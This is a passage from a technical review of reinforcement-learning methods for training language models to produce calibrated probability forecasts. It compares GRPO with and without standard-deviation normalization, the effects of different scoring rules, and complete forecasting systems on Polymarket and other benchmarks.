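### Group size and the stabilizing constant

Bereket and Leskovec do not report the group size they used to train the lookup table, or any runs that vary it. An exact calculation for a different problem gives some indication of how group size matters. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) studies agents whose software tools return random results. If a cache stores the first result and reuses it for the whole group, every rollout gets the same random result. Gupta's model has two actions, one with a fixed reward and one with a random reward.

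A forecaster who chooses between reporting 50 percent and one other probability faces the same problem, because a report of 50 percent gets the same reward whatever happens. In Gupta's main example, the fixed action gives a reward of 0.9, and the random action gives 1 with a probability of 80 percent and 0 otherwise. Apart from a change of scale, these are almost exactly the log rewards for reporting 50 percent and 99.9 percent on an event with an 80 percent chance. Reporting 50 percent is better, with an average reward of −0.69 compared with −1.38 for reporting 99.9 percent.

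The table gives the expected update for a policy that starts out equally likely to give either forecast. A positive number means that training moves the policy toward 99.9 percent. Only the signs can be compared between columns.

| Group size | Mean-centering only | Divided, one shared outcome | Divided, separate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.013 | +0.150 | +0.150 |
| 8 | −0.022 | +0.278 | +0.112 |
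| 32 | −0.024 | +0.295 | −0.060 |
| 64 | −0.025 | +0.298 | −0.079 |

If each rollout could have its own outcome, a large enough group would correct the direction of the update in this example. When all rollouts share one outcome, a larger group strengthens the push in the wrong direction. Gupta proves that the normalized update then depends only on which action is more likely to earn the higher reward, not on the size of the difference. The forecaster therefore moves to 99.9 percent whenever the event has more than a 50 percent chance, whereas a comparison that accounted for the size of the difference would require a chance of about 90 percent.

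In the same calculation, any positive stabilizing constant ε reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the update then changes direction at a probability between 50 percent and the honest threshold. At the common value of 0.0001, the reduction is negligible. Gupta checked 540 combinations of group size, starting policy, payment and probability. With a shared outcome, the update pointed in the wrong direction in 108 of them under normalization and in none under mean-centering. He chose the combinations to show the mechanism, so the proportion doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

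### What a lookup table leaves out

Training the table of 1,980 numbers differs from training a language model in three ways. Training changes the likelihood of each of the table's reports directly, whereas a language model reaches its report through hundreds of tokens of reasoning. A correction to one category of the table leaves the other 19 unchanged, but correcting a language model's forecast on one question also changes its forecasts on others. Finally, each simulated category has about 500 outcomes, and more can be generated, while a real question has only one.

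These simplifications strengthen the case against the division. The simulations had no poor reasoning, scarce data or interference between questions that could explain the collapse, and the runs with and without the division were otherwise identical. The good calibration of the other methods is weaker evidence about language models, because it shows only that those methods can find the right probabilities when outcomes are plentiful and each category has its own parameters.

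There is some evidence that a real language model can behave like the table when its answer is a single token. Gao and colleagues had their 9-billion-parameter model answer four-option prompts with one letter, so they could read its whole policy from the probabilities of the four letters. After training with the division, in groups of four and eight, the probability of each option was within one percentage point of the solution they had computed numerically. Their rewards depended on how varied the answers were and involved no random event, so the result supports using small models in general more than it supports any claim about forecasts.

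### Language models trained on simulated outcomes

The coin-flip experiment in Levy's thesis adds reasoning to the simulation by training a language model on school arithmetic. The prompts did not hint that an answer would be used as a probability. Because the reward fell with the squared distance between the answer and the simulated outcome, the correct answer was still the best one to give. The experiment tested whether the model would get better at arithmetic when coin flips were its only feedback on the answers.

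The first two runs differed only in the coin flips, but one model ended near the version trained on the true answers and the other near the version rewarded only for its format. Levy therefore repeated the experiment with more sets of flips. The runs averaged 65 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The version trained on the true answers reached 75 percent, which is four standard deviations higher, so training on random outcomes clearly reduced accuracy.

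Levy also concludes that the flips were usually harmful. This is less certain, because the format-only version's score of 67.5 percent was only one standard deviation higher and came from a single run.

The harm, if there was any, may have come from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the correct answer is 70, and half of a group answers 70 while the other half answers 90. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correct answer earns 0.04 more on average, so mean-centering alone favors it. With the division, 90 gets an advantage of +1 in the 70 percent of cases where the flip comes up 100 and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.4, so training would teach the model to give the wrong answer.

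The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of different amounts of noise, because all the probabilities lay between 25 and 75 percent, where the variance of an outcome is between 0.19 and its maximum of 0.25. Levy suggests that training on true probabilities is faster by orders of magnitude. This is plausible given how many outcomes it takes to detect a small error, but no run was long enough to measure the difference. Repeating the experiment without the division, and recording the distance from the correct answer instead of exact matches, would distinguish between the two explanations.

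Damani and colleagues simulated harder questions, in which the model had to infer the probabilities from evidence. Each question had five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw between zero and five random draws, then had to predict the next draw and state its confidence, or answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 such questions, once with the Brier reward added to the correctness reward and once with the log reward added instead. The Brier version predicted the right option 34.4 percent of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02 and a Brier loss of 0.22. The log version answered −1 to nearly every question and was never right.

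Because the process is known, one can calculate how well an ideal forecaster would do. If all sets of hidden probabilities are equally likely, which the paper does not specify, the best possible accuracy is 33 percent and the best possible Brier loss is 0.21. The Brier version was therefore about as good as possible, allowing for some luck in the test questions. The same assumption explains why the log version gave up so completely. Under correctness plus log, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than giving up only when confidence is above 65 percent. Even five identical draws justify a confidence of only 60 percent, so giving up was the best response to every question.

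This is better evidence that a language model can learn probabilities from single outcomes than the lookup table was, since every question had its own hidden probabilities. But it doesn't establish that the model used the draws to set its confidence. A model that named the most frequent option and always stated 34 percent would also be well calibrated, and its Brier loss would be 0.226, close to the reported 0.22. Telling the two apart requires comparing stated with ideal confidence for each pattern of draws. The simulation makes that possible, but the published results give only averages.

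## Training runs on real outcomes with and without normalization

Three groups of researchers have trained language models on real outcomes both with GRPO's division by the standard deviation and without it:

| | Bereket and Leskovec | Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters |
| Subject | Effects of turning down a gene | Yes-or-no questions from Polymarket | Polymarket events, mostly with several options |
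| Training questions | About 6,100 | About 10,000 | 3,965, on 1,028 events |
| Reward | Log | Brier | Brier in one pair of runs, log in another |
| Rollouts per question | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Passes over the questions | 15 | 1 | About 1 |

(The number of gene questions follows from the 12 batches of 512 in each pass.)

The gene questions come from a published experiment on human leukemia cells. Biologists lowered the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of all the other genes changed. Bereket and Leskovec summarized these measurements as 50 patterns of activity and described each pattern to the model using 15 typical genes. The model had to state the probability that lowering a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern. The test questions were about genes not included in the training questions.

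These outcomes are only loosely random, because each answer is an average over many cells and repeating the experiment would probably give the same answer in most cases. The uncertainty comes mainly from the model's limited information about genes. Bereket and Leskovec also matched the strong effects with an equal number of the clearest non-effects, which removes borderline cases and makes half of the answers yes. Strong effects are rare in the full data, so a forecast of 70 percent from this model would be far too high for a gene picked at random. If 2 percent of genes had a strong effect, the forecast corrected by Bayes' rule would be about 4.5 percent. The matching limits how the forecasts can be used, but the training methods can still be compared because they all had the same questions.

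In 2025, Turtel and colleagues had their model forecast each question as of a random date between the market's opening and scheduled close, using headlines from days before that date. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. Ye and colleagues had their model search a dated news archive itself. They tested it on 797 combinations of event and date, covering 230 events that closed after the training period, with four forecasts for each combination.

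### Overconfidence in all three studies

The gene experiment gives the largest difference:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Unnormalized GRPO | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

The model trained with standard GRPO had almost completely collapsed to the ends of the probability scale. Complete collapse at 67 percent accuracy would give an ECE of 0.32, not much above the measured value, and an average log reward of −1.53, far below the reward for always answering 50 percent.

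On the Polymarket questions, 39.3 percent of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 0.1 or above 0.9, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without division by the standard deviation, 7.9 percent were in those ranges. The model trained with standard GRPO wrote in one case that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." In another, it called the chance that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Macron that day "astronomically low", although the subject was certain to come up.

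These models' scores differ much less than their shares of extreme forecasts. The table gives the Brier loss on about 3,300 later questions after training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

| Training | Brier loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.207–0.221 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.210 | 0.200–0.220 |
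| Unnormalized GRPO | 0.206 | 0.199–0.213 |
| DPO | 0.205 | 0.197–0.213 |
| ReMax | 0.197 | 0.190–0.204 |

Leaving out the division improved the score by 0.004, but Turtel and colleagues report no direct test of that difference. The expected calibration error was 0.118 for the untrained model, about 0.097 for unnormalized GRPO and 0.051 for ReMax. Standard GRPO was somewhat worse calibrated than unnormalized GRPO. In this study, leaving out the division removed most of the extreme forecasts but did not by itself produce a well-calibrated model.

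Ye and colleagues ran the comparison under two rewards. The Brier loss here sums squared errors over all options, so it can be as high as 2. These are the scores after 39 training steps:

| Reward | Division | Brier loss | Log score | Unreadable, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

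With normalization, both scores were worse under both rewards, including the score the run did not train on. Normalized training also made the forecasts worse than those of the untrained model, which had a Brier loss of 0.731.

Unreadable answers account for about half of the difference in Brier loss under the Brier reward, because each one counts as a loss of 2. Excluding them, the average loss is about 0.714 with the division and 0.672 without it. Under the log reward, the same calculation gives 0.775 and 0.682, and nearly all of that difference must come from the probabilities because both runs gave few unreadable answers. To control for unreadable answers, Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were readable in both runs of a pair, and the gains from leaving out the division were still statistically significant.

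They then split the Brier loss into Murphy's terms. Normalization mainly worsened reliability, the term for miscalibration, and had little effect on resolution. The normalized models gave too much probability to their top option but picked the right option about as often. The differences in accuracy had p-values of 0.099 and 0.114, so a small effect is still possible. On questions with several options, the division can in theory flatten a forecast as well as sharpen it, but in these runs it sharpened forecasts.

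### Gibberish and guard-rails

Turtel and colleagues found a different problem with unnormalized GRPO. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a sentence, as in its answer about how many yards the quarterback Patrick Mahomes would run in the Super Bowl. Other answers contained broken-off phrases and words with missing letters.

Turtel and colleagues expected some instability. They reasoned that without the normalizing division, a few very bad forecasts can dominate an update, though the Brier reward limits this because it can't fall below −1. They also suspected that large, noisy sets of questions push a model toward producing nonsense when the reward doesn't clearly separate valid forecasts from invalid ones.

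The entropy bonus may better explain the gibberish. In the earlier group of forecasts (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), omitting the division makes the advantages four to ten times smaller. Turtel and colleagues kept the bonus at 0.001 in both runs, so it counted four to ten times as much relative to the forecasting reward. If the bonus applied to every token, as is usual, it favored unlikely words throughout the reasoning. The KL penalty also gained weight, but it could do little to prevent this because its reference kept moving. Ye and colleagues used no entropy bonus and report no such gibberish. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, which would take only one more run with the bonus at zero.

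Turtel and colleagues responded with guard-rails when they added 100,000 generated questions to the original 10,000. A scoring program subtracted reward for

- passages in another language that did not belong in the answer
- nonsense or random strings of characters
- a missing explanation of the forecast.

They also limited the length of responses and set a rule for stopping a run early. After training on the larger question set with these guard-rails, 13.1 percent of forecasts were in the outer tenths of the probability range. Gibberish became rarer, but one answer still contained the fragment "ould impact the price". Because the guard-rails and the extra questions were introduced together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

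### How close the trained models came to the market

On the same 3,300 or so questions, Turtel and colleagues compared the models from the larger training set with OpenAI's o1 and with Polymarket's own prices:

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| Unnormalized GRPO | 0.197 | 0.050 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
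| Model before training | 0.214 | 0.118 |

A second version of the paper uses a smaller test set of 1,265 questions, with filters against leaked answers. Leaks can occur because a market may settle before its scheduled close, so a random forecast date may fall after the news has reported the answer. On the filtered questions, the ReMax ensemble has a Brier loss of 0.190 and the market has 0.151. This gap of 0.039 is wider than the 0.031 gap on the larger test set.

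The ensemble is as well calibrated as the market by this measure, so its higher Brier loss must come almost entirely from weaker discrimination, meaning that its forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't less well than market prices did. The market prices also reflected newer information, because Turtel and colleagues recorded them at the exact time of the forecast but gave the model only headlines from before that day.

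Training with ReMax on 110,000 questions instead of 10,000 lowered the Brier loss of a single forecast only from 0.197 to 0.195, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Averaging seven forecasts from the model trained on 110,000 questions lowered the loss to 0.193. Most of the extra questions came from an automatic generator, and they may have taught the model less about Polymarket than real ones would have.

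Better calibration made the forecasts more useful for betting. In a simulation on the larger test set, each forecaster bought one share whenever its expected gain exceeded its own ECE. ReMax earned $127, unnormalized GRPO $111, o1 $92 and the untrained model $72. ReMax earned significantly more than o1 (p = 0.037) but not significantly more than unnormalized GRPO (p = 0.19). The ensemble's profits came from markets without a strong favorite. Its bets won about 10 percentage points more often than the prices implied when the market gave its favorite a 50 to 65 percent chance, 4 points more often between 65 and 80 percent, and no more often above 80 percent.

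### Other explanations for the differences

The comparison by Ye and colleagues is the cleanest of the three. Within each pair of runs, they kept the starting model, questions, group size, formatting penalties and optimizer the same. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so removing the division could not change the weight of either. The overconfidence appeared even though rollouts in the same group may have used different articles, a case the proof about the tilted target doesn't cover.

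Bereket and Leskovec's two GRPO runs also differed only in whether they used the division. Removing it gave the small KL penalty more relative weight, but this can hardly explain an ECE eight times lower, particularly as PPO and RLOO gave almost the same result as GRPO without the division. Their choice of checkpoint favors these three unnormalized methods. They evaluated all four methods at the fifteenth pass, where those three scored best on validation questions, although standard GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. They did this deliberately, to see where standard GRPO's forecasts would end up. Its ECE of 0.292 therefore comes from a run that a careful user would have stopped sooner.

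Turtel and colleagues likewise kept all other settings fixed between their two GRPO runs on 10,000 questions. Their ReMax run differed in several ways, any of which could explain why it did better than unnormalized GRPO. They replaced ReMax's usual baseline with a trained prediction of the reward and doubled the learning rate. According to their formulas, both GRPO versions also used clipping and divided each response's update by its length, while ReMax did neither.

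Larger updates alone probably do not explain the damage done by the division, even though a model that learns faster might become overconfident sooner. Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used versions of the Adam optimizer, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a general increase in their size. ReMax also had much better calibration than standard GRPO, despite having twice the learning rate.

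None of the three studies reports repeated runs with different random seeds. Ye and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the test events, so the intervals reflect variation in the questions but not in training. In the gene experiment, the three unnormalized methods serve as a partial replication, since their separate runs all ended with an ECE between 0.036 and 0.040. Ye and colleagues also have two pairs of runs that agree with each other. The small Brier difference between the two GRPO runs of Turtel and colleagues has no such support, and another seed might reverse it. The drop in extreme forecasts from 39.3 to 7.9 percent is much harder to attribute to chance.

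*EmoCaliber* (2025) offers weaker evidence from a different task, in which a model names the emotion that an image conveys and states its confidence. Standard GRPO produced confidences bunched above 90 percent. Removing the division and switching to a reward based on the log-likelihood eliminated this, but both changes were made at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *EmoCaliber* also found training on this task unstable, with small changes in the settings leading to very different results.

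### Did any normalized run stay calibrated?

No published run appears to show standard GRPO producing well-calibrated forecasts of uncertain events. In the three studies, groups of 4 and groups of 16 both led to overconfidence, which agrees with Gupta's calculation that larger groups do not help when all rollouts share one outcome. KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 did not prevent it either, but by the earlier estimate, stopping the drift would take a penalty of about 0.2, and none of the studies tried one that strong.

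Training length seems to matter more. The damage was mildest in the Polymarket experiment, where the model saw 10,000 questions once and its Brier loss ended slightly below that of the untrained model. In the gene experiment, the validation reward of standard GRPO fell for most of the run. Ye and colleagues evaluated every saved checkpoint and found that the gap between the normalized and unnormalized runs widened as training went on. This is expected if the target moves further out as the reports approach it. The damage does not require repeated questions, since the 39 steps in Ye and colleagues' runs, at 128 tasks per step, amount to little more than one pass over the data.

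A short normalized run could therefore end with acceptable forecasts, particularly if the untrained model was far off and the drift happened to move its forecasts toward the true probabilities. The trainer would have to stop at the right moment, which would differ between questions because forecasts drift faster for an event with a 90 percent chance than for one with a 55 percent chance.

The closest thing to an exception is DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, which normalizes the rewards for stated confidence and still greatly reduced calibration error in mathematics. A group's answers to a mathematics problem can include both right and wrong ones, so the standard deviation of their rewards reflects both outcomes and depends less on either one. This doesn't apply to forecasts of a single event, which all share one outcome.

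## Experiments that change only the scoring rule

Without the division, the advantages keep the scale of the scoring rule, so the choice of rule can affect what a model learns. In 2026 Turtel and colleagues measured this effect by training GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 questions, each time with a different strictly proper reward. Every run used Dr. GRPO, eight rollouts per question, 32 questions per step and 200 steps. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights (a rank-32 LoRA adapter).

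The questions were about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, 7 to 90 days ahead. For the test, each model gave five responses to each of 965 held-out questions, and each of its 4,825 forecasts counted separately.

| Reward | Brier loss | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
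| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the model. The Brier reward lowered the loss by 0.0213 (95 percent interval 0.0118 to 0.0314). The Beta(8,8) reward lowered it by 0.0130, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.0013 to 0.0258). The Beta(8,8) model ranked events about as well as the others, but its calibration was hardly better than the untrained model's.

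Turtel and colleagues also scored every model under every rule. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier loss and the log-trained model had the best log score, which suggests that each became good at the score it trained on. But the spherical-trained and Beta(2,8) models each came third of the five on their own scores, and the Beta(8,8) model came last on its own, so some rules seem to have been less effective training rewards even when the same rule was used for evaluation.

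### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier loss for different reasons. To separate the reasons, Turtel and colleagues used a decomposition that Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers published in 2021. It assumes that an event happens if a hidden, normally distributed quantity Z* with variance 1 is above zero. The forecaster sees only an imperfect signal Z and reports Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Three numbers describe the signal:

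- Bias, μ, is how far the signal's average lies above or below that of Z*.
- Information, γ, is the covariance between the signal and Z*.
- Noise, δ, is additional variance in the signal that has nothing to do with Z*.

For example, if half of all events happen, a forecaster with no bias, no noise and γ = 0.3 has an expected Brier loss of 0.202. Adding noise of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.217, while raising γ to 0.4 without adding noise lowers it to 0.185. Noise includes both disagreement between rollouts and the effect of irrelevant details that sway every rollout in the same way.

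The table gives each component's contribution to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier loss. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
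| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

(The totals come from the fitted model and are one to two points below the observed improvements.)

Most of the improvement came from reducing bias. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one, which suits a question set in which 27 percent of events happen. Log and Brier training produced almost the same total improvement, but the log-trained model gained more from lower noise and the Brier-trained model more from better information.

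If the log-trained model is less noisy, combining several of its responses should help it less, and it did. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier loss by 0.0026 for the log-trained model, 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0073 for the untrained one. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a low-noise model suits users who act on single forecasts, while a noisier model with less bias may do well when users can average several. They also propose combining models trained with different rewards but have not tested this.

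### Why the same optimum produces different models

A strictly proper rule favors the true probability for each question taken alone, but a model adjusts all its forecasts with the same parameters. Suppose that half the questions have a 10 percent chance and the model says 20, while the other half have a 70 percent chance and it says 60. Suppose also that training can only move both reports up or down by the same number of points. One group needs lower reports and the other needs higher ones, and each rule settles the conflict through its weight function w(q). Setting the average slope to zero gives these results:

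| Rule | w(0.2) / w(0.6) | Best common shift, in points | Final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.5 | −2.6 | 17.4% and 57.4% |
| Brier | 1 | 0 | 20% and 60% |
| Spherical | 0.67 | +1.7 | 21.7% and 61.7% |
| Beta(2,8) | 43 | −8.7 | 11.3% and 51.3% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.06 | +5.5 | 25.5% and 65.5% |

These differences would remain after unlimited training on unlimited outcomes, because they come from the restriction on the parameters rather than missing information. If the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, every strictly proper rule would lead it to report the average, 40 percent.

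A real language model is far more flexible than this, but it can't correct everything in 200 steps. The expected slope for a report q is (p − q)w(q), so the forecasts with the largest weights improve first. When most events in a set don't happen, many of the corrections are needed at the low end. Beta(2,8) puts its weight there, and the model trained with it had the largest reduction in bias. Beta(8,8) gives a report of 20 percent about a seventeenth of the weight of a report of 60 percent, and the model trained with it had the smallest reduction. Turtel and colleagues caution that Beta(2,8) may be especially sensitive to the share of events that happen. On a question set where 73 percent resolve to yes, most of its weight would fall where there are few forecasts.

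The weights may also explain the noise. When a policy's reports vary slightly around the right probability, it loses about ½w(q) times their variance. Under Beta(8,8), a model whose reports vary between 3 and 15 percent loses almost nothing, so training does little to make them more consistent. The log rule penalizes this variation heavily. The decomposition also counts it heavily, because it uses a normal scale, which stretches the distances between small probabilities.

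The very uneven weights of Beta(8,8) help explain its poor result on its own score. All smooth proper rules have the same signal-to-noise ratio on a single question, but a rule with very uneven weights draws most of each update from a few questions. This makes the updates noisier, much as training on a smaller dataset would.

### How much of the ranking could be chance

The main comparison has one training run per rule. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained the log and Brier models with three random seeds each:

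| Measure | Three runs with the log reward | Three runs with the Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 |
| Log score | −0.5096, −0.5099, −0.5184 | −0.5263, −0.5268, −0.5195 |
| ECE | 0.0336, 0.0312, 0.0632 | 0.0732, 0.0589, 0.0645 |
| AUROC | 0.7431, 0.7401, 0.7354 | 0.7331, 0.7334, 0.7521 |

The log reward now has the better average Brier loss, 0.1651 against 0.1662, reversing the order in the main comparison. The average AUROC is 0.7395 for both, so the Brier-trained model's lead in discrimination was probably luck. The log reward's lead on the log score is better supported, because all three log runs beat all three Brier runs, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the rules were equivalent. The log reward also has a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although the two sets of runs overlap.

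These repeats also give a rough estimate of how much results for the other rules vary between seeds. The Brier loss has a standard deviation of about 0.002 between seeds, so four runs that differed only in their seeds would typically span about 0.004. The log, Brier, spherical and Beta(2,8) models in the main comparison span 0.0032, so their order by Brier loss means little. The order also depends on how one samples the responses. With a single response per question, Beta(2,8) comes first at 0.1653, followed by spherical at 0.1654, Brier at 0.1655 and log at 0.1665.

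The Beta(8,8) result is harder to dismiss as chance, because its Brier loss, log score and ECE are all worse than in any of the six repeated runs, and the weight function gives a reason to expect this. However, the result comes from a single run, and the variation between seeds under that reward is unknown.

The differences in bias, information and noise held when the experiment was repeated. Across the three seeds, the Brier reward did 2.46 points better than the log reward on information, but 2.28 points worse on noise and 1.19 points worse on bias. Under the fitted model, each difference has a probability of more than 99.9 percent. That probability seems too high as a prediction about new runs, since it is based on many forecasts but only three training runs per rule. The equal AUROCs are consistent with these differences, because more noise can cancel the benefit of more information.

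Response length is another possible cause. The average response was more than seven times as long under Beta(8,8) as under the spherical reward, although no reward depended on length. The two models with the longest responses, Beta(8,8) and Brier, also had the largest information gains. Longer reasoning may have helped them extract more from the articles, and a different seed might have produced different lengths. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the runs used unequal amounts of computation, but they don't report response lengths for the repeated runs, which would help to separate the two explanations.

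### Comparisons in other experiments

Ye and colleagues were studying normalization, but their unnormalized runs also allow a comparison of the Brier and log rewards. Training on the Brier reward gave a slightly better Brier loss than training on the log reward (0.673 against 0.687), and a better log score too. Part of the gap is due to the log run having a few more unreadable answers. With one run per rule and no test of the difference, this evidence is no stronger than the small opposite result from Turtel and colleagues.

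When Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier score in RLCR with the log score, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.07 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 with either score on six other datasets. Accuracy on those six was 56.2 percent with Brier and 53.6 percent with log. The replacement changes more than the scoring rule's shape, because only the log version can reward a deliberately wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues avoided that problem and made a more specific prediction. They built two families of rules, here described by their weight functions for a stated confidence c:

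- Overconfidence-k has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + kc), which falls as confidence rises.
- Underconfidence-k has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − c)), which rises with confidence.

Under the first family, overstating confidence loses less expected reward than understating it by the same amount. With k = 1000 and a true chance of 50 percent, a stated confidence of 30 percent loses 1.7 times as much expected reward as a stated confidence of 70 percent. Stating the true chance still earns the highest expected reward, so a fully trained model would show no difference. In practice, models trained with rules from the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident than the rest. This pattern appeared with three small models and several datasets, except for a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, where many badly formatted answers disturbed the measurement. Because the theory fixed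 the order of the rules beforehand, this result is better evidence than the ranking of five forecasters that a rule's shape affects the trained model.

The shape of the scoring rule can also affect the answers. On easy problems from DeepMath-103K, accuracy was 51 percent with the correctness-plus-Brier reward but 33 percent with a hybrid rule that behaves like the log score near full confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right, if rated honestly, earns 0.25 on average under the first rule and 0.15 under the second. The hybrid therefore gives the model less incentive to attempt uncertain problems, although neither rule rewards deliberate mistakes.

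*REHEARSE* (2025) found much smaller differences. A language model plays 50 rounds of a game that scores its stated confidence, then answers new questions with the record of the game in its context. The log rule and another strictly proper rule differed on average by 0.011 in ECE and 0.007 in Brier loss across two models, two datasets and five seeds, within one standard deviation. The rule influences later answers through the text of the game, so the result is weak evidence about rewards in training.

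The idea that equally proper rules can train different models predates this work on forecasts. In 2024, Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models directly on the log, Brier and spherical scores of each next token, without reinforcement learning. Models trained from scratch learned fastest and ended best with the log score, and did worst with the Brier score. One reason is that the Brier score gives an untrained model a very small gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a model gives the right token a probability of about 1/32,000. The gradient of the Brier score with respect to that token's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) is then about 16,000 times smaller than that of the log score. A yes-or-no forecaster that starts at 30 percent does not have this problem.

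The ranking of the scoring rules changed when the models had already learned from the log score. Switching to the Brier score for the last part of training raised English-German translation quality from 27.6 to 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. For LLaMA-7B, a larger model, replacing the log score with either alternative during instruction tuning raised the average over four translation tasks by more than 3 points. In the English-German experiment, the log score became worse while the translations improved, so BLEU can't be used to judge which rule gave better probabilities.

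Shao and colleagues suspected that the log score also benefited from hyperparameters that earlier researchers had chosen for it. Turtel and colleagues likewise used one learning rate and one training length for all five rewards. Beta(8,8) might need a different learning rate or more steps, so tuning each rule separately could shrink its deficit.

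## Results from complete forecasting systems

A complete forecasting system combines a model, a source of questions, a way to gather evidence, a reward and a training method, and its published score usually reflects all of these choices. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, an agent that searches a dated news archive before it forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions generated from news articles. Levy trained small models to match Polymarket prices. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to state each team's chance of winning while an American football (NFL) game is in progress.

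| | Ye and colleagues | Turtel and colleagues | Levy | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 106 billion | 32 billion | 1.5 to 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Reward | Brier | Log | Log, against market prices | Closeness to past win rates |
| Advantage | Mean-centering only | Mean-centering only | Standard GRPO | Policy gradient, kept off the reasoning |
| Training data | 3,965 tasks on 1,028 events | 5,120 questions | 512 markets | Situations in NFL games |
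| Result | Brier loss 0.731 → 0.626 | Brier loss 0.247 → 0.179 | Log score −1.66 → −0.42 (smallest model) | As well calibrated as the betting market |
| Market or crowd | Ahead of the model | Not compared | Used as the label | Slightly better Brier score |

The scores in different columns are not comparable because each group used its own questions, and Ye and colleagues' Brier loss has a maximum of 2 instead of 1. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* avoids ranking systems across papers. It cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which some left out the software around the model and none of the eight papers on agents reported what their forecasts cost to compute.

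### Finding evidence and reading it

Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on two benchmarks covering March to May 2026. Forecast-Dojo is the set of Polymarket events described earlier, and FutureX is a collection of forecasting questions. They used 343 FutureX questions from its two lowest levels. They also tested the untrained model with BLF, a program from Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). BLF has a model keep an explicit statement of its beliefs and revise it as it gathers evidence, without changing the model's weights.

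| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo Brier | Accuracy | FutureX Brier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| Untrained model | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Untrained model with BLF | 0.671 | 45.8% | 0.592 | 51.1% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |
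| AlphaBet, several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high setting | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Training brought AlphaBet close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no special training for this task, but both still scored worse than the crowd. By geometric mean, Claude gave the actual outcome 69 percent as much probability as the crowd did, and AlphaBet gave it 67 percent as much.

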